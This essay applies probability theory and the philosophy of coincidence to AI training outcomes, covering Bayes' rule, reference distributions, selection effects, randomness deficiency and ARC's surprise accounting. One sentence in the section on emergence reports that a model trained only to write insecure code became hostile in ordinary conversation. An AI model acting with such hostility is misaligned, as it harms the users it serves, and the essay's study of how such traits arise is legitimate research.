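# Whether improbable outcomes of AI training need a special explanation

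## What it means to call a training outcome improbable

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until the network does well on example data. Training ends at one of an enormous number of possible settings of the weights, and the finished system's abilities and dispositions depend on that setting. It is possible to compute a tiny probability for whatever the system turns out to do. People who study AI disagree about what that low probability implies.

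Some people argue that a training outcome was so improbable that something special must explain it, and some writers go further and conclude that nobody should expect such an outcome at all. Others answer that every particular outcome is improbable, so nothing needs explaining. *Six easy pieces*, by Feynman, Leighton and Sands, illustrates this second answer with a joke in which Feynman marvels at having seen the license plate ARW 357 in the parking lot, out of millions of plates in the state. The joke does not settle the matter, though. The philosopher Dan Baras points out in *Introducing an idea* that a long run of strictly alternating heads and tails is exactly as improbable as a jumbled run of the same length, yet only the alternating run gives anyone grounds to suspect the coin.

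### How training arrives at one network

*Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, starts with the simplest trained model, a straight line. The line has two parameters, a and b, and each pair of values, such as a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, is one candidate model. Training means finding the pair whose predictions have the smallest squared error, and for a line a computer can calculate that pair directly. A neural network is a far longer formula, with thousands to many billions of parameters, and its best values can't be calculated directly.

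Training is a search that starts from randomly generated weights. The network makes predictions on some training examples, and a loss function measures how bad they are. The program then computes the gradient, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes as the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. The gradient shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. The program adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process from the new weights. This is gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses only a small random batch of examples. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure. A single number, the random seed, fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed follow the same procedure but end at different weights.

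Training minimizes a network's error on the training examples, but only as a means to low error on new data. *NN Generalization* (Isola, 2024), a lecture for a deep learning course at MIT, distinguishes these two errors. Performance on inputs outside the training data is called generalization. The training examples do not determine it, since a network can fit all of them and give any output at all elsewhere. Many solutions fit the training examples, and which one a run reaches depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others.

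*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images in ten categories. Each of the network's 75,958 weights can only be +1 or −1, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks, a number almost 23,000 digits long. The researchers trained the network on at most 600 images and tested it on 10,000 others.

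### Specific outcomes and outcome classes

A specific outcome is one exact result, such as one setting of all 75,958 weights or one exact behavior on every input. An outcome class is a set of specific outcomes that share a property, such as reading at least 85% of new digits correctly.

The difference is easiest to see in a device with four on/off inputs and one on/off output. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies neural networks on a system of this size. The inputs have 16 possible combinations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to fill in the device's table of answers. If every table is equally likely, each has a probability of 1 in 65,536. Now suppose that one of the tables is correct.

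| Description of the outcome | Tables that match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one named input | 32,768 | 1 in 2 |
| Correct on eight named inputs | 256 | 1 in 256 |
| Correct on all sixteen inputs | 1 | 1 in 65,536 |
| Correct on at least twelve inputs, no matter which | 2,517 | about 1 in 26 |

Each input named in the description halves the probability, while the device stays the same. Anyone can therefore get a small probability by describing the result more finely. Broadening the class of results enough can likewise make its estimated probability as large as you like. Hand (2015), a statistician writing about his book on improbable events, calls this the law of near enough.

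It is easy to confuse the probability of one specific outcome with the probability of a group of outcomes. Philosophy Now's *On Probability and Life's Little Miracles* discusses a card deal in which each of four players received a complete suit, and cites a 1939 calculation that puts the odds at about 1 in 2.2 × 10^27. That figure covers all 24 ways to hand four suits to four players. Any single deal, perfect or not, is 24 times less likely, at about 1 in 5.4 × 10^28. The article's remark that any given deal is exactly as likely as the perfect one is therefore true only of one specific perfect deal.

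*Another Non-Anthropic Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its answer to the puzzle on the distinction between outcomes and events. In probability theory, an event is a set of outcomes, and probabilities belong to events. On the post's account, someone who tosses a coin ten times with nothing particular in mind observes the event "some unremarkable mixture of heads and tails", which happens almost every time. Someone who wrote down a sequence beforehand was watching for a much rarer event. The account explains why random number generators don't constantly surprise us. It is less clear about why some events are worth watching for, and commenters pressed the post's author on this point.

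### Improbable relative to what

A probability also needs a reference distribution, meaning the distribution over outcomes relative to which somebody calls an outcome probable or improbable. Writers on training have at least five in mind, and often do not say which:

- Random weights. Set every weight by chance and stop there, without any training.
- Random weights that fit the training data. Keep drawing networks at random and throw away every one that makes a mistake on the training examples.
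- Repeated runs of the same procedure. Hold the architecture, data and method fixed and change only the seed.
- All tasks or models examined. Pick one at random from the collection that somebody surveyed.
- A forecaster's beliefs. Take the probability that a person gave to the outcome before seeing it, on the information available at the time.

The answer for one and the same property can change completely from one of these to another. Take "reads at least 85% of new digits correctly". With ten categories, blind guessing gets about 10% right. If every way of labeling the 10,000 test images were equally likely, the probability of reaching 85% would be below 1 in 10^6,700. That figure is only an illustration, because networks with random weights do not produce all labelings equally often: Mingard and colleagues found that random weights make some functions vastly more probable than others,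 with a lean towards simple ones. Good digit readers are still far too rare to find by drawing. Pakman and colleagues note that earlier experiments with drawing weights until a network fits the data stopped at 32 training examples and two categories, because the computing cost rises so fast beyond that. (Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put a number on the probability of drawing a small trained language model in this way.)

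Pakman and colleagues used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate that a typical network with random weights that fit 600 training images classifies 75.0% of the test images correctly. The share of such networks falls quickly on either side of that value, so a score of 85% would be rare. Gradient descent on 600 images reached 88.5%, with a spread of half a point. A score of at least 85% is therefore close to certain in repeated runs of gradient descent, although it is very rare among random weights that fit the training data.

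An outcome's probability also depends on what counts as "the same procedure." Training on small batches instead of all 600 images at every step lowered the average score to 81.7% and raised the spread to 4.1 points. If those scores follow a bell curve, only about one run in five would reach 85%.

Repeated runs can also split into two clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last layers of each to random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies fell into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing.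 When exam questions made up more than 20% of the mix, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The probability that this model learns the format can therefore be given only for a specified mix.

Researchers use the word "emergent" in two different senses. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that emergence has come to mean the sudden and unpredictable appearance of capabilities as models grow in size, computing power and training data. Some researchers dispute that the jumps are real, and have found other measures on which the same capabilities improve smoothly. Zhao and colleagues argue that individual runs really do either have a skill or lack it, but that the probability of acquiring it can rise gradually with size, so a chart with one run per size shows a sudden jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning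 Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness over the course of training, in ten differently seeded versions of each of five small language models. Researchers also call unintended traits "emergent" when they spread from narrow training, as when a model trained only to write insecure code becomes hostile in ordinary conversation. Emergence in this second sense concerns the effect of particular training examples rather than what larger models can do, and it can happen at a single model size.

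### Bayes' rule

Whoever argues from "this was improbable" to "so something special explains it" is comparing two hypotheses, often with only one of them stated. Bayes' rule says how the comparison should go. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In symbols, with E for the evidence:

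P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

Suppose a model gets exactly 90 of 100 exam questions right, and its developers wonder whether the questions leaked into the training data. Before seeing the score, they gave a leak a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They estimate that the probability of scoring exactly 90 is 6% with a leak and 0.3% without one. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1 in favor of a leak.

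Suppose the developers also list which 90 questions the model got right. There are about 17 trillion such lists. If all of them are equally likely, with or without a leak, both probabilities shrink by a factor of 17 trillion, and the likelihood ratio is still 20. A small probability therefore matters only if some rival hypothesis with a reasonable prior makes the same evidence much more probable. The reply that every particular outcome is improbable is correct, but it doesn't follow that no outcome can favor one explanation over another.

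Prior odds often come from a base rate, which is how often a class of outcome occurs in a defined population of cases. If a hundred car alarms go off on a street in a year and one of them is caused by a theft, the base rate of theft among sounding alarms is 1%. That is a sensible starting point for someone woken by an alarm. Alarms that follow the sound of breaking glass are a different population, with a different base rate.

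A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the outcome of a case affects whether it is chosen or reported. The badly built houses in an old town fell down long ago, so a visitor who sees only the good ones may conclude that builders two centuries ago did better work than builders do now. Training results can be distorted in the same way. If a run has a 5% chance of success and a team does twenty runs, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64%. A reader who hears only about the success will think the team had a 5% chance of getting it. Hand's law of selection covers the extreme case, in which people decide what counts as a success after seeing the result and can therefore make success as probable as they like.

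### Expectation, evidence and cause

A person who asks why the digit network does so well on new images may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers.

Someone who asks how probable a training outcome is may want to know before training whether to expect it. If people have already run the procedure many times, she can answer from the record of those runs without understanding why the procedure works. If the procedure is new, she can only forecast the result. A forecaster who trusted classical learning theory could reasonably have thought that a model with 75,958 weights and only 600 training images was unlikely to perform well.

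Or she may want to know whether the result is evidence against some hypothesis. The rule for odds then applies, and she has to compare that hypothesis with another. Suppose the hypothesis is the classical expectation that a network with far more weights than examples will fit the examples and fail on everything else. A score of 88.5% on new images is strong evidence against it, because such a score is much more probable if networks favor simple solutions. The rarity of good digit readers among random weights matters only if one of the hypotheses is that training amounts to a random draw.

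Third, she may want to know what caused the result, which requires a comparison in which one ingredient changes. Pakman and colleagues made such a comparison. Random weights that fit the 600 training images already classify 75.0% of new digits correctly, so the architecture and the data account for most of the improvement over the 10% expected from blind guessing. Gradient descent adds another 13.5 points, at least in this small network.

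Baras finds a related ambiguity in the phrase "calls for explanation". People use it to say that a fact makes them curious, that they lack an explanation for it, or that they have reason to believe it has an explanation of some special kind. Only the last of these is a reason to reject a theory on which the fact is a coincidence. He also points out that a jumbled series of coin tosses has an explanation of sorts in the speed and position of each throw, but that this doesn't make the series any less coincidental. A complete log of a training run, with its seed, its batches and every update to the weights, would explain the exact final weights in the same way, but it wouldn't show whether a run from another seed would produce a model that reads digits just as well.

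## Philosophical arguments about when improbability calls for explanation

Philosophers who ask when an improbable fact calls for explanation usually start with coins, because nobody disputes the probabilities. Suppose someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin a hundred times and gets a hundred heads. If the coin is fair, that sequence has a probability of 2^-100, or about 1 in 1.3 × 10^30, the same as any particular jumbled sequence. Nearly everyone would suspect the coin was unfair after a hundred heads but not after a jumbled sequence, and Bayes' rule shows that they would be right in both cases.

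### The coin calculation

Before the tosses, give the hypothesis that somebody rigged the coin to land heads a prior probability of one in a million. A coin rigged in this way lands heads a hundred times with certainty, while a fair coin does so with probability 2^-100, so the likelihood ratio is 2^100. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives about 10^24 to 1 in favor of rigging. Most of the tosses were unnecessary. Twenty heads multiply the odds by 2^20, which is a little over a million, so after twenty heads a rigged coin is already as probable as a fair one. Every further head doubles the odds. (Counting such doublings is one way of measuring surprise in bits.)

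A cheat could also have rigged the coin to produce the jumbled sequence, but nobody had any reason beforehand to think a cheat would prefer that sequence to any other. The one-in-a-million probability of rigging is therefore divided evenly among all 2^100 possible sequences. If the coin was rigged, the probability of getting this particular sequence is 2^-100, the same as for a fair coin. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of rigging stays at one in a million.

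Making the hypothesis more specific after the fact doesn't help. "Rigged to produce exactly this jumble" fits the tosses perfectly, so they raise its odds by a factor of 2^100. But its prior was one in a million divided by 2^100, or about 8 × 10^-37, so its odds only rise to one in a million again.

Now suppose that a stranger wrote down the jumbled sequence before the first toss, and the coin then landed in exactly that order. A cheat would have had a specific sequence to match. If the prior probability that somebody rigged the coin to match what the stranger wrote is again one in a million, the calculation is the same as for a hundred heads.

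| Result of the tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if rigged | Odds on rigging afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred heads | 2^-100 | 1 | about 10^24 to 1 |
| A jumble | 2^-100 | 2^-100 | about 1 to 1,000,000 |
| A jumble that someone wrote down beforehand | 2^-100 | 1 | about 10^24 to 1 |

Even if cheats were equally likely to choose any of a thousand simple patterns, rather than always choosing heads, the odds for a hundred heads would still be about 10^21 to 1. The odds do depend on which rival explanations somebody has thought of. For example, the stranger may have swapped the paper after the last toss. If the prior probability of a swap was one in a thousand, a swap is now a thousand times more probable than a rigged coin. The tosses are overwhelming evidence against chance, but they do not show which trick was used.

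The rival to chance can even be quite vague. Suppose that the coin lands alternately heads and tails a hundred times, which is something no familiar way of weighting a coin would produce. Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, argues that we should still stop believing that the coin is ordinary. Writing C for that belief and E for the tosses, he uses a theorem of probability:

P(C | E) < 1/2 if and only if P(C) / P(not C) < P(E | not C) / P(E | C)

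If C starts out a million times more probable than its denial, the alternating sequence makes C less probable than its denial as long as the sequence is more than a million times as probable without C as with it. Its probability without C therefore only has to exceed roughly 8 × 10^-25. Baras thinks experience shows that it does, because natural constraints often produce simple patterns and people who interfere with things tend to produce results that mean something to them. He contrasts this with a monkey that types a string of gibberish. A demon with a special liking for that string would have made the monkey type it, but the prior probability of such a demon is so low that the typing gives nobody a reason to believe in one.

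### Horwich and Schlesinger on surprise

In 1982 the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed an account of surprise that fits these calculations. On his account, an event is surprising when it is improbable given our beliefs about the circumstances and its occurrence substantially lowers our confidence in those beliefs. Our confidence falls in this way when some initially implausible rival view would make the event highly probable. Ten fives in a row from a die are surprising because a weighted die would produce them. The sequence 1642346124 is equally improbable, but it gives us no reason to doubt that the die is fair.

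Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, finds two conditions in this account: the event undermines our beliefs, and a rival hypothesis makes the event highly probable. An event can meet the first condition without the second. Suppose we are 90% confident in our beliefs, and an event with an overall probability of 0.1% lowers our confidence to 50%. If there is only one rival hypothesis, it gives the event a probability of just 0.5%. Horwich told Baras in correspondence that he regards the loss of confidence as the official condition, and that a rival that makes the event probable is one way to meet it.

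George Schlesinger held that a surprising event is improbable in itself and also belongs to an improbable kind. Only two of the 2^100 possible sequences consist of a hundred identical results, whereas nearly all of them are mixtures with no obvious pattern. His two levels are close to the distinction between specific outcomes and outcome classes. Any mixture also belongs to a very small kind if it is described in enough detail, so Schlesinger needs a rule for which kinds count. A natural rule is to count the kinds that some credible rival hypothesis favors, but that comes close to Horwich's account.

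Schlesinger also objected to Horwich with a case like one David Harker later used. An infallible oracle guarantees that a die is fair and its rolls are independent, and the die then lands on five ten times in a row. No rival hypothesis is left, yet we would be at least as astonished as without the guarantee. Baras agrees that we would be astonished but answers that this is only a feeling, and that given the guarantee we ought to conclude that the ten fives were a coincidence. Similarly, someone who wins a million dollars in a lottery is astonished without having any reason to think the draw was rigged. The calculation supports Baras, because a rival hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

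He objects to Horwich's account for different reasons. Many philosophers want to argue that because a fact calls for explanation, we should give up any theory that leaves it unexplained. If "calls for explanation" just means "undermines our beliefs about the circumstances", this argument is circular, because we would already have to know that the fact undermines the theory.

Another problem with the version that requires a rival is that there always is one, since we can invent a magician who loves whichever sequence came up. Horwich therefore admits only rivals whose prior probability is not negligible. Baras replies that the conditions are then hard to satisfy together. For an event E and a rival K, the probability of E given K can be at most P(E) / P(K). If "improbable" means below 0.001 and "not negligible" means above 0.01, any admissible rival gives the event a probability below 0.1.

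The coin example shows the problem. Before the tosses, the overall probability of a hundred heads was about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that somebody had rigged the coin. The probability is 2^-100 only if we assume the coin is fair. Baras accepts that the difficulty largely disappears if the account requires the event to be improbable on our assumptions, as Harker's version does, but he thinks the account then adds nothing. If a rival hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and gives probability 0.9 to an event whose overall probability is 0.01, Bayes' theorem raises the rival's probability to 0.9. This gives us good reason to believe the rival without using the idea of surprise.

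### Expected facts can still need explaining

Horwich, Schlesinger, Harker and Roger White all held that a fact must be improbable to call for explanation. Andreas Mogensen wrote that "no one disputes the necessity of this condition," but Baras disputes it in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?*. If a trustworthy friend tells you that a coin always lands on the opposite side from its previous toss, you will expect the tosses to alternate. The alternating sequence is then highly probable for you, but it needs an explanation just as much as before.

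He also uses an arithmetic example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Typing any row, column or main diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. This could not have been otherwise, so its probability is 1 on the standard rules, but it hardly looks like a coincidence. The explanation is that the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 1,221 × (91a + 10d), which is always a multiple of 37 because 1,221 is 33 × 37.

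These cases show that a person can fully expect a fact without knowing why it holds. But improbability still matters as evidence. The friend's testimony had already persuaded you that the coin was not ordinary, and the tosses were consistent with what she said. They were still extremely improbable for an ordinary coin, and the likelihood ratio uses that probability.

### Whether "striking" does any work

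Baras defends a more radical view, eliminativism, which holds that we should stop sorting facts into striking and non-striking ones. He argues against what he calls the striking principle, which says that when a fact is striking, and a theory implies that the fact has no explanation, we have a reason to reject the theory or to doubt the fact. People accept this principle because of examples such as the alternating coin. Baras argues that the axioms of probability, together with what we know about coins and people, already give the right answer in those examples, and that the principle adds only the term "striking", which no one has managed to define.

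Orderliness doesn't define "striking" either. If a thrown stone moved through the air at random, we would want an explanation because we know how stones normally move. Baras also warns that the word "striking" can make an argument look stronger than it is. Many philosophers say that the universe's suitability for life is striking and infer a designer or many other universes. It is much less clear where the prior probabilities would come from in this case than for coins and dice, because nobody has watched universes form.

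The phrase "calls for explanation" also confuses philosophers of physics. The universe seems to have begun in a state of very low entropy, which is extremely improbable by the measure physicists commonly use. Huw Price and Craig Callender have argued over whether this calls for explanation. According to Shenker and Baras, in *Calling for Explanation*, their dispute is mostly verbal, because they mean different things by the phrase.

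Bhogal's (2024) *Calling for Explanation*, a review of the book in which Baras makes his full case, defends the idea of striking facts with an example from cosmology. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 kelvin, in every direction. It comes from regions so far apart that, on the Big Bang theory of the 1960s and 1970s, they could never have exchanged heat. Supporters of that theory could account for the even temperature only by assuming very special starting conditions. This problem helped to motivate inflationary theories, which explain the uniformity more satisfyingly. Bhogal stresses that an irregular pattern of temperatures would have been no problem for the older theory, even though it would not have explained that pattern either.

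Once inflation has been proposed, Bayes' rule can deal with much of this example. Inflation makes a uniform temperature far more probable than arbitrary starting conditions do, and no comparable hypothesis favors one particular irregular pattern. It is harder to explain why physicists were right to look for an alternative to arbitrary starting conditions before they had one, which is part of what people wanted the idea of a striking fact to explain. Baras himself says that the Bayesian framework is a poor model of this situation, since it has no place for a hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet.

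Baras answers that experience has taught us to expect causes behind simple patterns. Bhogal finds this an odd description of his own experience, since every simple pattern of coin tosses he has seen was due to chance. He also suspects that the answer assumes what it needs to show. Suppose someone defends simple scientific theories by saying that such theories have usually turned out to be true. We have observed only that scientists usually concluded they were true, and those scientists already favored simple theories. Similarly, if we have classed patterns as "not chance" partly because they were striking, we cannot use our record of past patterns to show that we could have done without the idea of strikingness.

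Bhogal's strongest case comes from Baras's own book. In it, physicists learn to magnify subatomic particles and find a beautiful poem in a familiar language on every one. This would obviously need an explanation, yet there are too few relevant observations to justify priors for the possible hypotheses. Baras admits that he cannot fully explain why we would be so confident, but he says this gap no more proves the striking principle than gaps in science prove the existence of God. That is fair, but it leaves eliminativism with an unsolved case of its own. Bhogal notes that Baras rejects eleven definitions of strikingness in one chapter, largely because of problem cases.

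Baras and Bhogal would reach the same conclusions about coins. They disagree about cases where we have little background knowledge. Network training differs from those cases in one important respect, because developers can repeat a run many times and count the results, which nobody can do with universes.

### Whether chance can explain an improbable result

Suppose that the coin really was fair and landed heads a hundred times by luck. Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1960s set the terms of this debate, would have said that telling us so does not explain the result. He thought that an explanation should show that the event was to be expected, so a statistical law explains an event only when it makes the event highly probable. Penicillin explains why a patient recovered from a streptococcal infection, because nearly everybody who takes it recovers. If one patient in a hundred stays ill, the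 same statistics do not explain her case. Awkwardly, this rule implies that a jumbled sequence of a hundred tosses lacks an explanation too, because every exact sequence is improbable.

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that Hempel had confused explaining an event with being able to predict it. A chance process produces its rare results in the same way as its common ones, so whoever understands the process understands both equally well. Wesley Salmon dropped the demand that a statistical explanation make the event highly probable. For him, an explanation cites factors that change the event's probability. The standard example is paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, yet syphilis is part of the explanation when somebody does. On Peter Railton's account, we explain the decay of a single atomic nucleus by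 deriving the probability of decay from physical theory, however small it is, and adding that the nucleus did decay. This explanation is complete if nature is truly indeterministic.

Jeffrey, Salmon and Railton make the stronger case, at least for processes that really are random. But they assume that the event came from a chance process of the kind described. Someone who sees a hundred heads needs the likelihood ratio to judge whether that assumption is true. She can consistently hold that chance would explain the hundred heads perfectly well if it had produced them, and that it almost certainly did not.

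How good an explanation is also depends on what exactly it is meant to explain. Bhogal's *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* discusses a case devised by the philosopher Tamar Lando, in which a boy throws a ball that bounces off two balconies. It strikes the highest A on a piano on the first balcony and then the highest A on a piano on the second. The ball's exact path explains very well why it struck those two keys, but it doesn't explain well why both pianos sounded the same note, because that could have happened in many other ways, most of them involving a different path.

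Bhogal measures this by precision and robustness. An explanation is precise if the facts it cites would lead to the event in most possible situations where those facts hold. It is robust if those facts account for the event in most possible situations where the event happens. As an explanation of the matching notes, the ball's path scores well on precision but badly on robustness. On this view, a coincidence is a match for which we have only such overly specific explanations.

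He contrasts the pianos with an observation by John Arbuthnot, an eighteenth-century doctor, who found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. If each year were equally likely to go either way, the probability of this would be 2^-82, or about 1 in 5 × 10^24. A complete physical history of every birth would explain the exact totals, but the regularity would still look like an enormous fluke. A better explanation is that natural selection tends to even out the numbers of the sexes at maturity and, because more boys than girls die in infancy, favours more male births. This explanation would also apply to a great many other possible histories of London in which boys outnumbered girls.

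Similarly, a log of a training run is too specific to explain why a network reads digits well, because runs with quite different logs also produce networks that do. Explaining this requires finding what those runs have in common.

### One trial and many trials

People often explain an improbable event by supposing that there were many attempts. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who walks into a room, sees a pair of dice land on double six, and concludes that the players must have been rolling for a long time. He called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. The probability that this roll would be a double six was 1 in 36 whether or not there had been earlier rolls, so the result is no evidence about how long the game has lasted.

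*Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* traces the use of this idea in cosmology to a 1987 article in which Hacking applied it to John Wheeler's theory of a universe that repeatedly expands and collapses. In *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, White (2000) extended the charge to every argument that infers many universes from the fact that ours permits life. His objection rests mainly on the difference between "this universe permits life" and "some universe permits life". A large number of universes raises the probability that some universe permits life, but it does not raise the probability that this one does if, as Friederich explains, the universes do not influence each other and have no common cause.

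In the dice example, the strength of the evidence depends on how the outcome is described. The probability of at least one double six is 94% in a hundred rolls and 2.8% in a single roll. "Some roll came up double six" therefore favors a hundred rolls over one by about 34 to 1, while "this roll came up double six" favors neither. A person who knows the more specific fact is not justified in ignoring it and reasoning from the weaker one.

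Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, replies that the answer depends on the procedure that selected the universe we observe. If the gambler waits outside and the players call her in as soon as somebody rolls a double six, being called in is good evidence that there have been many rolls, because any double six would have brought her in.

The opposing side also has an example in which the observer could not have seen a failure. *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) describes a woman, Jane, who learns that her IVF doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilize the egg, and that she exists because he rolled five sixes, a 1 in 7,776 chance. Jane would be wrong to infer that many other doctors have been rolling dice, because their rolls could not have made her own doctor's success more likely. Her case differs from the gambler's in that only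 her own doctor's sixes could have produced her, whereas any double six would have summoned the gambler. White and Bradley disagree about whether our place in the universe is more like the gambler's or Jane's.

For training runs, we can usually find out which case applies. The procedure described earlier succeeds in 5% of single runs and at least once in 64% of batches of twenty. If a team will report any success it gets, a report is about 13 times as likely with twenty runs as with one. If the team chose a single seed in advance and would have published the result whatever it was, a success is no evidence of how many other runs there were. The number of runs doesn't explain why that particular run succeeded in either case.

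Many trials also do less to explain away a suspicious result than people tend to think. If a million people each toss a fair coin twenty times, the probability that somebody gets twenty heads is about 61%, so a newspaper could well find such a person. But if one coin in a million is rigged to land heads, that crowd will contain about one rigged coin and about one lucky tosser. The odds that the person in the newspaper has a rigged coin are still roughly even, as they were for a single tosser with twenty heads. A hundred heads is so improbable that there could never have been enough attempts to make it likely. If eight billion people had each tossed a coin a hundred times every minute since the Big Bang, the probability that anyone had got a hundred heads would be about 1 in 22,000.

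### The reply that every outcome is improbable

The reply completely refutes one argument, that a hypothesis must be wrong or incomplete if it gave the result a tiny probability. Every sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses has probability 2^-100, so by this argument the fair-coin hypothesis would be wrong or incomplete whatever the sequence. It is equally mistaken to call the digit network's weights mysterious because they are one of 2^75,958 possible settings, since the same is true of any other setting, including one that makes the network useless.

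The reply fails when there is a credible rival hypothesis that makes the result much more probable. Otherwise, it would also dispel the suspicion that a coin is rigged after a hundred heads in a row, or even a thousand. The rival hypothesis can be vague, but its prior probability must be set without looking at the result. The hypothesis that a cheat wants heads meets this condition, but the hypothesis that a demon loves one particular jumbled sequence does not.

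The reply that every outcome is improbable is false when applied to classes of outcomes. The probabilities that a run succeeds and that it fails add up to one, so success and failure cannot both be improbable. Most people who argue about training have classes in mind, such as "reads at least 85% of new digits correctly" or "behaves honestly with users". If the procedure succeeds in 5% of runs, a developer should expect the next run to fail, even though the exact weights of any failed network are also improbable.

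The reply also leaves open what caused a result. If a trained network has a property that is extremely rare among networks with random weights, that counts against the idea that training is a random draw, but it is not yet evidence for any particular account of why training favors the property. Different accounts can fit the finished network equally well and still imply different results for other data or another training method.

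## Mathematical measures of how much a surprising fact leaves unexplained

Information theory measures the surprise of an event as the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

surprise of E = −log₂ P(E)

An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. The bits of independent events add up, so 100 heads in a row from a fair coin carry 100 bits.

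Any particular jumbled sequence of a hundred coin tosses also carries 100 bits, so the number of bits alone can't identify the facts that need explaining. Identifying them requires comparing the number of bits with a second quantity, such as the length of a description.

### Patterns where a model predicts noise

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, propose that a result is surprising when it is much simpler to describe than a random result would be. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the result. The randomness deficiency of a result x, relative to a distribution P, is then

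d(x | P) = log₂(1 / P(x)) − C(x | P)

where C(x | P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and can look up probabilities in P.

Suppose thirty coin tosses give 100100010011010011011111111100. The probability of this string is 2^-30, so the first term is 30 bits. The string has no apparent description shorter than itself, so the second term is also about 30 bits and the deficiency is about zero. Thirty zeros have the same probability, but "Print thirty zeros" describes them. Maguire and colleagues set the second term to 18, the number of characters in that phrase, as a stand-in for the length of a real program. The deficiency is then 12 bits.

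A deficiency is informative when a low probability is not, because few strings have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^19 programs of 18 bits or less and 2^30 possible strings, so fewer than one string in 2,048 has a deficiency of 12 bits or more. This also gives Schlesinger a rule for deciding which kinds of outcome count without first looking at the result. In Bayesian terms, thirty zeros would have a probability of roughly 2^-18 under a rival hypothesis that some short program produced the string, compared with 2^-30 under chance. The likelihood ratio against chance would be about 2^12, or 4,096, in line with Horwich's account of surprise.

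Randomness deficiency does not require anyone to name a rival hypothesis. Maguire and colleagues contrast it with a Bayesian measure by Baldi and Itti, who equate surprise with how far an observation shifts a person's beliefs among the hypotheses she is considering. But a brick that comes through the window is surprising because she was not considering it. Randomness deficiency therefore helps with the case that Baras found hard to model, in which nobody has yet thought of a better hypothesis. An almost uniform temperature across the sky takes far less space to describe than an irregular one, so physicists could have counted it as surprising before anyone proposed inflation. However, a high deficiency is only a reason to look for a cause. Someone startled by a cloud shaped like a dog may sensibly decide that it was a fluke.

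Maguire and colleagues also tested whether people notice such patterns. They showed 130 students a randomly generated Irish lottery ticket, with six numbers from 1 to 45, among four decoy sequences, and asked them to rank the five by how likely each was to be the ticket. The students ranked the real ticket first 64% of the time, and 66% of the time with a second ticket, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers had chosen only decoys that were easier to compress than the ticket, so a student who avoided patterns would do well.

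No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers wrote a simple compressor that encodes the gaps between successive numbers. It uses 12 bits for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and an average of 30.9 bits per draw for 624 real draws. Since 23 bits are enough to number every possible ticket, an ordinary ticket would have a negative deficiency. The compressor can rank tickets by how patterned they look, but its figures are not true deficiencies.

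A short description can also leave a great deal unexplained. In a 2026 overview of its research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, discusses AlphaZero, a neural network that learned to play board games without a training set. A program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is in principle a complete description of AlphaZero, because running it again would reproduce every weight. Yet reading the program does not reveal which features of the weights make the network play well.

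### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* puts the explanation itself on the bill. The method asks how surprising a fact remains once we have an explanation, and it charges for every part of the explanation that just happened to work out:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on/off inputs. All the inputs feed both the top and bottom halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE whatever the inputs are.

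With no explanation, the fact looks like 256 coin tosses, one for each combination of inputs, that all came up TRUE. The total is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. But an OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 results now contributes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to about 107.25 bits.

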